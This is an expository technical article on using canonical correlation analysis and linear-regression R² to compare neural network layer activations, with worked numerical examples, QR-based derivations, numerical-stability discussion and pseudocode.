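# Canonical correlation analysis and linear regression R² as measures of similarity between neural network layers

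## Layers as activation matrices, and the question of when two are similar

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and linear regression are statistical methods for relating one set of measurements to another, and researchers use both to measure how similar two neural network layers are. A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and outputs a single number, its activation. If we feed the same inputs to two networks and record the activations of one layer in each, we get two tables of numbers. CCA finds weighted sums of the neurons in one table that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the neurons in the other. Linear regression predicts the neurons in one table from those in the other, and its score, R², is the share of the variance that the prediction explains. The average of the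 squared canonical correlations equals the R² of a regression that predicts a set of perpendicular, equal-length directions for the first layer instead of its raw neurons.

Researchers usually make such comparisons to find out whether networks that perform alike also work alike internally. The networks may differ only in their random starting weights, or they may differ in depth, width or training data. Comparing outputs is not enough, because, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out, two networks can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently. Hidden layers are also harder to compare than outputs, because a hidden neuron's position has no fixed meaning across networks, whereas the third output of two image classifiers stands for the same category in both.

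### From a layer to a matrix

A layer's activation matrix contains the activations of its neurons on n inputs, such as photographs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Let X be the matrix of the first layer, with p₁ columns, and Y the matrix of the second, with p₂ columns. Both have n rows, and matching rows correspond to the same input. By convention, p₁ ≤ p₂.

A row holds the whole layer's response to one input, which is what most people think of as a "representation". CCA and regression work with the columns, each of which holds one neuron's responses to all n inputs. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, explain why it is reasonable to describe a neuron this way. A complete description would list the neuron's output for every possible input, which nobody can write down, so they use its responses over a finite dataset. Each neuron is then a vector in n-dimensional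 space. Any similarity score therefore describes two layers on a particular set of inputs, and a different set may give a different score.

The first step is to centre the activation matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column. The inner product of two centred columns (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is then proportional to the covariance of the two neurons, and the cosine of the angle between the columns is their correlation. Klabunde and colleagues note that centring assumes that adding a constant to a neuron's output makes no important difference.

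Convolutional layers, common in image models, need a further decision. Such a layer applies the same c filters at every position of an h × w grid, so one image yields h × w × c numbers instead of a simple list. Raghu and colleagues describe two ways of fitting these into a matrix:

- Treat each grid position as an extra example. The matrix has n·h·w rows and c columns.
- Flatten everything into features. The matrix has n rows and h·w·c columns.

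In a network whose first layer has 55 × 55 positions and 96 filters, one image contributes 3,025 rows of 96 numbers if positions are used as examples, and a single row of 290,400 numbers if the layer is flattened. Raghu and colleagues use positions as examples when they compare the same layer across training runs or training steps, since each position then receives the same patch of the image in both matrices. They flatten when comparing layers at different depths, where the patches do not correspond. Klabunde and colleagues warn that flattening discards the spatial layout for most scores, because those scores ignore the order of the columns, which now represent positions as well as filters. They also warn that using positions as examples requires the two grids to have the same height and width, unless the smaller one is enlarged.

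Text models break their input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces one list of activations per token, so the natural choice is to give each token a row. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They had trained their Transformers to translate English into German, and 3,000 sentences gave them 75,804 rows. Each sublayer of their Transformers performs four operations in sequence, so they also had to choose where in that sequence to record the activations, and the results varied with the choice.

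### Why neurons cannot be compared one by one

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. Nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same order, so comparing X and Y column by column, neuron 1 with neuron 1, does not work.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, searched for an ordering that would match the neurons of one network to those of another. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights to nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For every neuron in one network, they then looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. Many neurons had a close match, but 17% of those in the first convolutional layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share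 rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers before falling to 75% in the fifth. The results were much the same when they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also registers non-linear dependence.

Li and colleagues suggest that one reason strict pairing fails is that two networks can represent the same information with different numbers of neurons. Suppose one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five to represent the same information. Five pairs may match well, but the sixth neuron is left with a partner that is almost unrelated to it.

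A toy case with four inputs makes the point exactly. Layer A has neurons a₁ and a₂, and layer B has neurons b₁ and b₂, all of them already centred:

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Every neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every neuron in B, so no pair matches closely. But b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ − a₂, so any response pattern that is a weighted sum of A's neurons is also a weighted sum of B's, and vice versa. The set of all such patterns is called the layer's column space, and A and B have the same one.

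Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy regression task and plotted the most active neurons of each over the dataset. The curves looked unrelated, but after the two layers were aligned using weighted sums of their neurons, the leading pairs of curves almost coincided, apart from flips of sign. Li and colleagues compared larger classifiers by fitting a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second were enough to predict a neuron in the other network fairly well. They concluded that networks share subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them. For the three deeper layers, though, the linear map predicted poorly even without the penalty, and they could not say why.

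In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried matching small groups of neurons instead of single ones. They counted two groups as a match only if every neuron in either group lay, within a set tolerance, in the space spanned by the other group. They found very few small matches, even in layers close to the input or the output. The remaining option is to compare whole layers, either by measuring how closely their column spaces line up, as CCA does, or by measuring how well one layer's neurons can be predicted from all the neurons in the other, as regression does.

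### The linear algebra the two methods need

When n = 3, the space of response patterns is ordinary three-dimensional space. A layer with two neurons gives two arrows from the origin, and its column space is the plane that contains both.

An *orthonormal basis* for that sheet is a set of arrows in it, each of length one and all at right angles, whose weighted sums reach every point of the sheet. Rotating the arrows together within the sheet gives another orthonormal basis. If the arrows are the columns of a matrix Q, then QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. In the toy case, halving a₁ and a₂ gives such a basis, since they are perpendicular and each has length 2. For real layers, the thin QR decomposition produces one.

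*Orthogonal projection* sends an arrow v to the nearest point of the sheet, QQᵀv. This is the shadow v would cast on the sheet if light fell at right angles to the sheet. The remainder, v − QQᵀv, is perpendicular to the sheet, so by the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of v is the sum of the squared lengths of the shadow and the remainder.

R² follows directly. Let v be the centred responses of a single neuron, and let Q be an orthonormal basis for the column space of the layer Y from which one wants to predict it. Any linear prediction is a point in that column space, and the best one, by least squares, is the nearest point, which is the shadow. R² is the share of v's variance that this prediction captures:

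R² = 1 − ‖v − QQᵀv‖² / ‖v‖² = ‖Qᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. R² ranges from 0, when v is perpendicular to everything in Y, to 1, when v lies in Y's column space. It equals the squared cosine of the angle between v and its projection onto that space, so with a single predictor R² is the ordinary correlation squared. In the toy case, predicting a₁ from b₁ alone gives an R² of 0.71², or one half. Adding b₂ as a second predictor raises R² to 1.

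The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation, where either rotation may include a flip. The matrix therefore maps a unit circle to an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the *singular values*, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. In symbols, A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the rotations and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal. For a centred activation matrix, the columns of U with non-zero singular values form an orthonormal basis for the column space, and each squared singular value is proportional to the layer's variance along the corresponding direction.

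Two matrix norms recur in this subject, and both can be computed from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. The *Frobenius norm*, ‖A‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The *nuclear norm*, ‖A‖_*, is the sum σ₁ + σ₂ + …. If a matrix turns a unit circle into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 4, its Frobenius norm is 5 and its nuclear norm is 7. For a centred activation matrix, the squared Frobenius norm is proportional to the layer's total variance, so it is the natural norm to use for R², which measures a fraction of variance. The nuclear norm appears when one averages canonical correlations without squaring them.

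### Three kinds of invariance

A similarity score s(X, Y) is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to either layer never changes the score. Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al. both define the following properties.

*Invariance to rotation*, or more formally to orthogonal transformation, means that s(XU, YV) = s(X, Y) whenever U and V are square matrices with UᵀU = I and VᵀV = I. Such matrices rotate or reflect the n inputs in the space where each neuron is an axis, preserving the distances and angles between them. Reordering the neurons is a special case.

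*Invariance to uniform rescaling*, also called isotropic scaling, means that s(αX, βY) = s(X, Y) for any positive numbers α and β. Uniform rescaling multiplies every neuron's activations in a layer by the same factor, so it preserves the angles between inputs and changes all distances in proportion.

*Invariance to any invertible linear transformation* means that s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for all invertible matrices A and B. The neurons in each layer can be mixed and rescaled in any way that another linear transformation could undo. This includes rotation and uniform rescaling, but also multiplying one neuron's activations by a thousand while leaving the others unchanged. Such transformations can change the distances and angles between inputs almost arbitrarily, but they preserve the column space of each activation matrix.

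The toy layers show how these invariances differ. B comes from A by a reflection followed by a uniform stretch of √2, so any similarity score with the first two invariances must be perfect for this pair. If b₂ alone is then multiplied by ten, only invariance to invertible linear transformation still guarantees a perfect score. Researchers disagree about which invariances a similarity score for neural networks should have.

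### A short history

The mathematician Camille Jordan introduced the angles between two subspaces in 1875, according to Zhu and Knyazev (2012) in *Angles between subspaces and their tangents*. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest available between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. In 1936 the statistician Harold Hotelling, working with data, arrived at the cosines of these angles as the successive highest correlations between weighted sums of two sets of variables, now called canonical correlations. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), a review of the subject, stresses that they are the same whichever orthogonal basis is used for each subspace.

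Statisticians then looked for ways to reduce a list of canonical correlations to one number. K. C. S. Pillai used the sum of their squares in 1955. Haruo Yanai's 1974 measure, the generalized coefficient of determination, is the average of the squares. Its name suggests the link to regression, where R² is called the coefficient of determination.

Raghu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet used CCA to compare deep representations, although neuroscientists had used it to compare modelled with measured brain activity. Their method first discards each layer's low-variance directions, then runs CCA and reports the plain average of the correlations. Two years later, Kornblith and colleagues compared CCA and regression as similarity scores for neural networks. They knew of no earlier work that had used linear regression to measure the similarity of network representations. Li and colleagues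 had fitted linear maps between networks in 2015, but they reported prediction errors and sparsity, and did not propose R² as a score. Kornblith and colleagues added a short derivation in an appendix, which shows that replacing the neurons of X with an orthonormal basis for their column space makes the R² from regressing X on Y equal to Yanai's average of squared canonical correlations.

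## Computing canonical correlations from thin QR decompositions

If w_X lists one weight per neuron of X, the weighted sum of the neurons is the vector Xw_X, with one entry per input. CCA looks for the weights w_X and w_Y that give Xw_X and Yw_Y the highest correlation. Both matrices are centred, so the correlation is the inner product of the two vectors divided by their lengths, and the first canonical correlation is

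ρ₁ = max (Xw_X)ᵀ(Yw_Y) / (‖Xw_X‖ ‖Yw_Y‖)

where the maximum runs over all weights that give non-zero sums.

The second canonical correlation comes from the same search with two added constraints, which Kornblith and colleagues write as perpendicularity conditions. The new sum of X's neurons must be perpendicular to the first sum from X, and the new sum of Y's neurons to the first sum from Y. Perpendicular centred vectors are uncorrelated, so the search cannot return the first pair again. Each later search adds the preceding pair to the constraints. If no neuron in X is an exact weighted sum of the others, and the same holds for Y, there are p₁ searches, after which X has no perpendicular directions left. None of the ρᵢ can be negative, because reversing the sign of every weight in w_X makes a negative correlation positive.

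Take two layers with two neurons each and four inputs:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | −7 |
| 3 | −5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Every column sums to zero, so the matrices are already centred. Neuron x₁ is five times y₁, so their correlation is 1. The inner product of x₂ and y₂ is 7 + 7 − 1 − 1 = 12, and their lengths are 2 and 10, so their correlation is 0.6. The two remaining pairs, x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁, have a correlation of 0. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6, the same as the correlations of the two matched pairs. In real layers, neurons rarely pair off this way, and applying the definition means solving a chain of optimisation problems, each of which depends on the answers to the earlier ones. The QR decomposition reduces this chain to a single standard matrix computation.

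### From neurons to perpendicular directions

The thin QR decomposition writes X as Q_X R_X. The n × p₁ matrix Q_X has orthonormal columns that span X's column space, and the p₁ × p₁ matrix R_X is upper triangular, meaning that every entry below its diagonal is zero. ("Thin" distinguishes it from the full version, in which Q is n × n.) The simplest way to compute it by hand is the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which goes through the columns from left to right:

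1. Divide the first column, x₁, by its length r₁₁. The result is q₁.
2. Compute r₁₂ = q₁ᵀx₂ and subtract r₁₂q₁ from x₂. What remains is perpendicular to q₁. Call its length r₂₂, and divide by it to get q₂.
3. For each further column, subtract its projections onto all the q's found so far, then divide the remainder by its length.

Column j of X is a linear combination of q₁ to q_j only, so R_X is upper triangular. The diagonal entry r_jj is the length of the part of column j that is orthogonal to the earlier columns, so it is zero only if neuron j's activations are an exact weighted sum of those of the earlier neurons. If the columns are linearly independent, every diagonal entry is non-zero and R_X is invertible.

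Now write Y = Q_Y R_Y in the same way and define new variables a = R_X w_X and b = R_Y w_Y. Then

Xw_X = Q_X R_X w_X = Q_X a and Yw_Y = Q_Y R_Y w_Y = Q_Y b

Since R_X is invertible, every a corresponds to exactly one w_X, so a search over all a covers the same weighted sums as a search over all w_X. The gain is that lengths become simple. Because Q_XᵀQ_X = I,

‖Xw_X‖² = aᵀQ_XᵀQ_X a = aᵀa = ‖a‖²

and likewise ‖Yw_Y‖ = ‖b‖. Correlation does not depend on the scale of either vector, so, as *Canonical Correlation Analysis* notes, the search can keep to vectors of length one. The denominator is then 1, and the correlation becomes

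corr(Xw_X, Yw_Y) = aᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y b

The constraints also simplify. Two weighted sums of the columns of Q_X, with coefficient vectors a and a′, have the inner product aᵀQ_XᵀQ_X a′ = aᵀa′, so they are perpendicular exactly when a and a′ are.

### The singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y

Let M = Q_XᵀQ_Y. This matrix is p₁ × p₂ regardless of the number of inputs, and each entry is the correlation between one basis vector of X and one of Y. CCA finds the unit vectors a and b that maximize aᵀMb, then the best pair perpendicular to the first, and so on. The singular value decomposition of M gives all of these pairs at once.

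Write M = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_p₁ on the diagonal of Σ, and let c = Uᵀa and d = Vᵀb. Then

aᵀMb = aᵀUΣVᵀb = σ₁c₁d₁ + σ₂c₂d₂ + …

The vector c has length one because U is a square orthogonal matrix, and d has length at most one. No σᵢ exceeds σ₁, so the sum is at most σ₁(|c₁d₁| + |c₂d₂| + …). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds an inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so the sum in brackets is at most 1 and the correlation is at most σ₁. Setting a and b to u₁ and v₁, the first columns of U and V, attains this maximum because u₁ᵀMv₁ = σ₁. For the second pair, a must be perpendicular to u₁ and b to v₁, so c₁ = d₁ = 0. The first term of the sum disappears, and the same argument gives a maximum of σ₂. Repeating it for each pair shows that ρᵢ = σᵢ for every i.

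Undoing the substitution recovers the weights. Since a = R_X w_X, the canonical weights are the columns of

W_X = R_X⁻¹U and W_Y = R_Y⁻¹V

and the canonical variables are XW_X = Q_X U and YW_Y = Q_Y V. In practice nobody needs to invert R_X. The system R_X W_X = U is triangular, so its last row gives the last weight directly, the row above then gives the next, and so on upwards. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) obtains the weights by this method, which goes by the name of back substitution.

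The constraints require the canonical variables of X to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise those of Y. In the solution, the i-th variable of X is also perpendicular to the j-th variable of Y whenever i ≠ j, although the constraints don't require this, because their inner product uᵢᵀMvⱼ is zero unless i = j. Each canonical variable therefore correlates only with its partner in the other layer.

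### The example by hand

In the example, x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 2, so Gram–Schmidt only has to rescale them:

q₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½) and q₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½)

R_X has rows (10, 0) and (0, 2). The neurons of Y are also perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 10, so the columns of Q_Y are (½, ½, −½, −½) and (0.7, −0.7, −0.1, 0.1). The four inner products give M the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.6). The singular values of a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries are those entries, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6.

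If we replace x₂ with the sum of the two columns of X, x₂′ = (6, 4, −4, −6), the two neurons of X become near copies, with a correlation of 0.98. Their correlations with individual neurons of Y also change considerably. The correlation between the second neurons of the two layers drops from 0.6 to 0.12, and the correlation between the second neuron of X and y₁ rises from 0 to 0.98.

The QR decomposition goes as follows. The first column is unchanged, so r₁₁ = 10 and q₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½). For the second column,

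r₁₂ = q₁ᵀx₂′ = 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10

and subtracting 10q₁ = (5, 5, −5, −5) from x₂′ leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). This has length 2, so r₂₂ = 2 and q₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½). R_X now has rows (10, 10) and (0, 2), but Q_X is the same as before. M is therefore also the same, and the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.6.

The weights for the second canonical variable do change. For the original X, they were (0, 0.5), so the variable was half of x₂. For the altered X, solving R_X w = (0, 1) gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the variable is half the difference between the two neurons. Both calculations give the same vector q₂. A large weight on a neuron is therefore a poor guide to its importance, because the weight depends on which other neurons are in the layer.

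### Canonical correlations as angles

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, proved the result about singular values in geometric terms. They started from Jordan's successive smallest angles between two subspaces, now called principal angles and written θ₁, θ₂ and so on. For unit vectors the cosine of the angle is the inner product, so minimising the angle means maximising the inner product. This is the CCA problem with column spaces in place of layers, and hence

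ρᵢ = cos θᵢ

A canonical correlation of 0 means a right angle, and a correlation of 1 means an angle of zero, which corresponds to a response pattern that both layers can produce exactly. The number of canonical correlations equal to 1 is the number of dimensions the column spaces share. If all p₁ canonical correlations are 1, X's column space lies inside Y's.

Each centred column in the example has four entries that sum to zero, so all centred columns lie in a three-dimensional space. The column spaces of X and Y are two planes through the origin of that space. Any two such planes share at least a line, so one of the correlations is 1. This would be true of any two layers with two independent neurons each and only four inputs, whether or not the layers are related. Only the second correlation is therefore informative about their similarity. It is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the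 planes, which is about 53°.

Björck and Golub point out that the angles are always unique but the vectors that attain them need not be. If two canonical correlations are equal, applying the same rotation to the corresponding pair of canonical variables in both layers leaves every correlation unchanged. This ambiguity affects interpretations of individual canonical variables but not scores that use only the correlations. When the data are noisy, near-ties cause almost as much trouble as exact ties.

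### Why the choice of basis does not matter

Gram–Schmidt gives a different Q_X if the neurons come in a different order, so one needs to check that the canonical correlations do not depend on it. Let Q and Q′ be two orthonormal bases for the same column space, and let B = QᵀQ′. The columns of Q′ already lie in the space, so projecting them onto it changes nothing: QQᵀQ′ = Q′. In other words, Q′ = QB. Moreover,

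BᵀB = Q′ᵀQQᵀQ′ = Q′ᵀQ′ = I

so B is a rotation or reflection. If we change the bases of both layers, with Q_X′ = Q_X B_X and Q_Y′ = Q_Y B_Y, the matrix of inner products becomes

M′ = B_XᵀMB_Y = (B_XᵀU) Σ (B_YᵀV)ᵀ

The matrices in brackets still have orthonormal columns, so this is a singular value decomposition of M′ with the same Σ as before, and the canonical correlations are unchanged.

In the example, rotating q₁ and q₂ by 45° within their plane (and flipping one of them) gives the basis vectors (1, 0, 0, −1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2. The new M has rows (0.71, 0.42) and (0.71, −0.42). It is no longer diagonal, and none of its entries is 1 or 0.6, but its singular values are still 1 and 0.6 because its columns are perpendicular and have those lengths.

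Canonical correlations are also invariant to every invertible linear transformation of either layer. If A is invertible, any weighted sum of the columns of XA is a weighted sum of the columns of X, since (XA)w = X(Aw). The reverse also holds, since Xw = (XA)(A⁻¹w). X and XA therefore have the same column space, so an orthonormal basis for one is an orthonormal basis for the other, and the canonical correlations are the same. The same argument applies separately to Y, so applying different invertible transformations to the two layers doesn't change the correlations either. Replacing x₂ with x₁ + x₂ was a transformation of this kind.

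Kornblith and colleagues use the same algebra to draw a more general conclusion. If a similarity score is invariant to rotation and reflection, applying it to Q_X and Q_Y instead of X and Y makes it invariant to all invertible linear transformations, because such a transformation of X can only rotate or reflect Q_X. CCA therefore discards the relative sizes of a layer's directions when it orthonormalises the columns.

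The proof also explains why textbooks give formulas for CCA that look nothing like QR. A common one, which *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) uses to analyse language models, takes the singular values of

C_XX^(−1/2) C_XY C_YY^(−1/2)

where C_XX and C_YY are the covariance matrices of the two layers and C_XY contains the covariances between them. The matrix X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) is another orthonormal basis for X's column space, and the same construction works for Y. The common factor in the covariances cancels, so the formula is simply M for this particular choice of bases. The left singular vectors of X provide yet another basis. *Efficient Dimensionality Reduction for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2012) remarks that they serve as well as the QR basis. In exact arithmetic all these methods agree.

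### Rounding error and near-duplicate neurons

The methods agree in exact arithmetic but give different results when a computer rounds. Before 1973, the standard way to compute canonical correlations was to form XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY and work from those. Björck and Golub objected that forming these products loses information that no later step can recover. They showed that when X or Y has only one column, the old method amounts to solving the normal equations of linear regression, which numerical analysts already avoided for the same reason.

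A variant of the example shows the loss. Let the second neuron of X be x₁ + 0.0005x₂, or (5.0005, 4.9995, −4.9995, −5.0005). This is an invertible transformation of the original layer, so the true canonical correlations remain 1 and 0.6. Single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, can represent these activations well enough. But XᵀX has rows (100, 100) and (100, 100.000001), and the computer rounds the last entry, which has nine digits, to 100. The rounded matrix is the same as that of a layer with two identical neurons, so it has no inverse, and the direction responsible for the correlation of 0.6 is lost. A QR decomposition computed from the activations themselves can still recover that direction to two or three digits.

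The usual measure of this danger is the condition number κ, a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. For the near-duplicate layer, κ is about 20,000. The singular values of XᵀX are the squares of those of X, so its condition number is κ², or about 400 million, which is too large for seven-digit arithmetic.

QR avoids the squaring, but the dependence on κ itself is a property of the problem and no algorithm can remove it. Björck and Golub bound the effect of a small perturbation of the data. If the activation matrices change by relative amounts ε_X and ε_Y, no principal angle moves by more than about

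√2 (κ_X ε_X + κ_Y ε_Y)

radians. With κ = 20,000, a relative change of one part in ten thousand is enough to make the bound useless, and the damage can be real. Suppose that the near-duplicate neuron's responses to the third and fourth inputs change by 0.001 each, so that it becomes (5.0005, 4.9995, −5.0005, −4.9995). Subtracting x₁ now leaves a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1) instead of (1, −1, 1, −1). The inner product of the new q₂ with the second basis vector of Y is 0.8, and the second canonical correlation jumps from 0.6 to 0.8. A change in the fourth significant digit of two activations has altered the first digit of the result.

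Differences in scale between neurons are comparatively harmless. Multiplying one column by a thousand raises the condition number κ but doesn't change the column space, so Björck and Golub recommend judging a matrix by its κ after scaling all columns to equal length. If κ is still high after this scaling, some neurons are nearly weighted sums of others.

Their tests show how errors grow as columns are added to a matrix and become closer to linearly dependent. The columns were successive powers of evenly spaced numbers, and the computer had a precision of about eight digits. With 5 columns, the largest error in any cosine was 5 × 10⁻⁸. With 17, it was about 8 × 10⁻⁵, even with Householder's method, which builds Q from a series of reflections and is the more stable of the two QR methods they tried. Modified Gram–Schmidt, a reordering of the procedure above that accumulates less error, gave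 cosines of broadly similar accuracy, but its canonical variables were noticeably less orthogonal. With 17 columns, their departure from orthogonality was about 0.008, against less than 10⁻⁶ with Householder's method. Either method is therefore suitable for computing the correlations alone, but Householder's is better if the canonical variables will be interpreted or reused.

Very small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, because the cosine is almost flat near zero. In double precision, which stores about sixteen digits, *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that the cosines of angles below 10⁻⁸ typically came out equal. Björck and Golub solved this by computing sines from the part of Q_Y that lies outside X's column space, Q_Y − Q_X M. The Python library SciPy combines the sine and cosine methods. Similarity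 scores for neural networks don't need this refinement, because they use the cosines rather than the angles.

### When columns are dependent

Some layers have exactly dependent columns. A neuron that gives the same output on every input becomes a column of zeros after centring, and two neurons may be exact copies. A layer with as many neurons as inputs always has dependent columns, because the centred columns lie in a space of only n − 1 dimensions. When columns are dependent, R_X has no inverse, and plain Gram–Schmidt either divides by zero or, because of rounding, divides a column of rounding error by its own tiny length. The second outcome is worse because the result looks like a valid basis vector.

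The usual solution is column pivoting. At each step, the algorithm takes the column with the largest part orthogonal to the columns already chosen, so the diagonal entries of R_X decrease in size. The number of entries above a chosen tolerance is the numerical rank r_X, the number of independent directions in the layer, and the first r_X columns of Q_X form the basis. *Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015) and *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* both use pivoted QR for CCA, and Intel's *Computing principal angles between two subspaces* (2025), a recipe for its mathematics library, follows the same steps. According to Björck and Golub, truncating a singular value decomposition is a more reliable way to find the rank but requires much more computation. They add that pivoted QR can in theory overestimate the rank badly, though this rarely happens in practice.

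Choosing the tolerance always requires some judgment, because an arbitrarily small change in the data can alter the rank. For the near-duplicate layer above, the diagonal entries of R_X are about 10 and 0.001. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ keeps both directions and gives correlations of 1 and 0.6, while a tolerance of 10⁻³ keeps only one direction, with a correlation of 1. Both results are correct for the subspace in question, but they would lead to different similarity scores. An average should run over the r_X directions that remain, because dividing by p₁ would treat the redundant neurons as directions that Y fails to match. Dependent columns also leave the canonical weights undetermined, because weight can move from one copy of a neuron to another without changing the weighted sum. Björck and Golub choose the solution with the smallest weights. Ridge regularisation and the removal of low-variance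 directions deal with near-dependence more aggressively, but they also change what the score measures.

### The algorithm and its cost

In pseudocode, with "tol" as the relative tolerance:

```
CCA(X, Y, tol):
    subtract each column's mean from X and from Y
    Q_X, R_X, order_X = thin QR of X with column pivoting
    Q_Y, R_Y, order_Y = thin QR of Y with column pivoting
    r_X = number of diagonal entries of R_X larger than
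          tol * (first diagonal entry), ignoring signs
    r_Y = the same count for R_Y
    keep the first r_X columns of Q_X and r_Y columns of Q_Y
    keep the top-left r_X by r_X block of R_X, r_Y by r_Y of R_Y
    U, rho, V = thin SVD of transpose(Q_X) * Q_Y
    variables: Q_X * U and Q_Y * V
    weights:   solve R_X * W_X = U and R_Y * W_Y = V,
               add zero weights for the dropped neurons,
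               then undo order_X and order_Y
    return rho, variables, weights
```

A similarity score requires only the singular values, so the program can stop after the SVD and skip computing U and V. Rounding may produce a correlation slightly above 1, which the program should set to 1.

Most of the computation is in the QR decompositions. For a matrix with n rows and p columns, Björck and Golub count about 2p²(n − p/3) multiplications for Householder's method and np² for modified Gram–Schmidt. Computing the singular values of M takes about 2p₁²(p₂ − p₁/3), which does not depend on n. For two layers of 500 neurons and 10,000 inputs, each Householder decomposition takes roughly 4.9 billion multiplications, forming M takes 2.5 billion, and computing its singular values takes 0.17 billion. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the total, while doubling the width of both layers roughly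 quadruples it as long as n remains much larger than p. Starting from singular value decompositions of X and Y would give the same correlations, but *Conditional canonical correlation estimation based on covariates with random forests* (2020) uses QR because it needs less computation.

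## Why the squared canonical correlations add up to a regression R²

CCA gives p₁ correlations for each pair of layers, but a similarity score has to be a single number. Kornblith and colleagues average either the squared correlations, which gives R²_CCA, or the correlations themselves. In the worked example, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6, so R²_CCA is 0.68 and the plain average is 0.8. Only R²_CCA is the R² of a regression. To show that it is, we extend the formula for predicting a single neuron, R² = ‖Qᵀv‖²/‖v‖², to a target with many columns, and then choose a suitable target.

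### Predicting many columns at once

Let C be any centred matrix with n rows and m columns, and suppose we want to predict all of its columns from Y. A linear prediction has the form YB, where column j of B holds the weights for column j of C. Least squares picks the B that minimises ‖C − YB‖², the sum of all the squared errors. (For matrices, ‖·‖ here means the Frobenius norm.) Each column of B affects only its own column of errors, so this amounts to m ordinary regressions run side by side. If the columns of Y are linearly independent, the solution is the textbook one:

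B̂ = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀC

Now substitute the thin QR decomposition Y = Q_Y R_Y. Since Q_YᵀQ_Y = I, the product YᵀY is R_YᵀR_Y, and the fitted values are

Ĉ = YB̂ = Q_Y R_Y (R_YᵀR_Y)⁻¹ R_Yᵀ Q_YᵀC = Q_Y Q_YᵀC

R_Y cancels, so the fit depends on Y only through its column space. Each fitted column is the projection of a target column onto that space.

As with a single neuron, the residuals E = C − Q_Y Q_YᵀC are orthogonal to the fitted values, so ‖C‖² = ‖Ĉ‖² + ‖E‖². Since ‖Ĉ‖² = ‖Q_YᵀC‖²,

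R² = 1 − ‖E‖² / ‖C‖² = ‖Q_YᵀC‖² / ‖C‖²

This R² is the total explained variance across all columns divided by their total variance. This equals the average of the columns' separate R² values, weighted by each column's variance, so neurons with higher variance count more. The R² is in-sample, because the regression is fitted and scored on the same inputs.

### An orthonormal basis as the target

To get the identity, set C = Q_X. The columns of Q_X are weighted sums of centred neurons, so they are centred too. There are p₁ of them, each of length one, so the denominator is ‖Q_X‖² = p₁. The numerator is ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖², the squared Frobenius norm of M = Q_XᵀQ_Y (transposing a matrix does not change its norm). A squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, and the singular values of M are the canonical correlations. Therefore

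R²_CCA = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p₁ = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁

If X has linearly dependent columns, its rank r_X replaces p₁. In the example, M has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.6), so the score is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

R²_CCA can therefore be computed from the sum of the squared entries of M, without a singular value decomposition. The plain average of the canonical correlations does need the decomposition, because the entries of M don't directly give the individual singular values.

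We can also check the identity one column at a time. If we use the canonical variables of X as the orthonormal basis, each column correlates with only one canonical variable of Y, its partner. Its best linear prediction from Y is therefore ρᵢ times that partner, with an R² of ρᵢ². The columns all have the same norm, so the pooled R² is the average of the ρᵢ².

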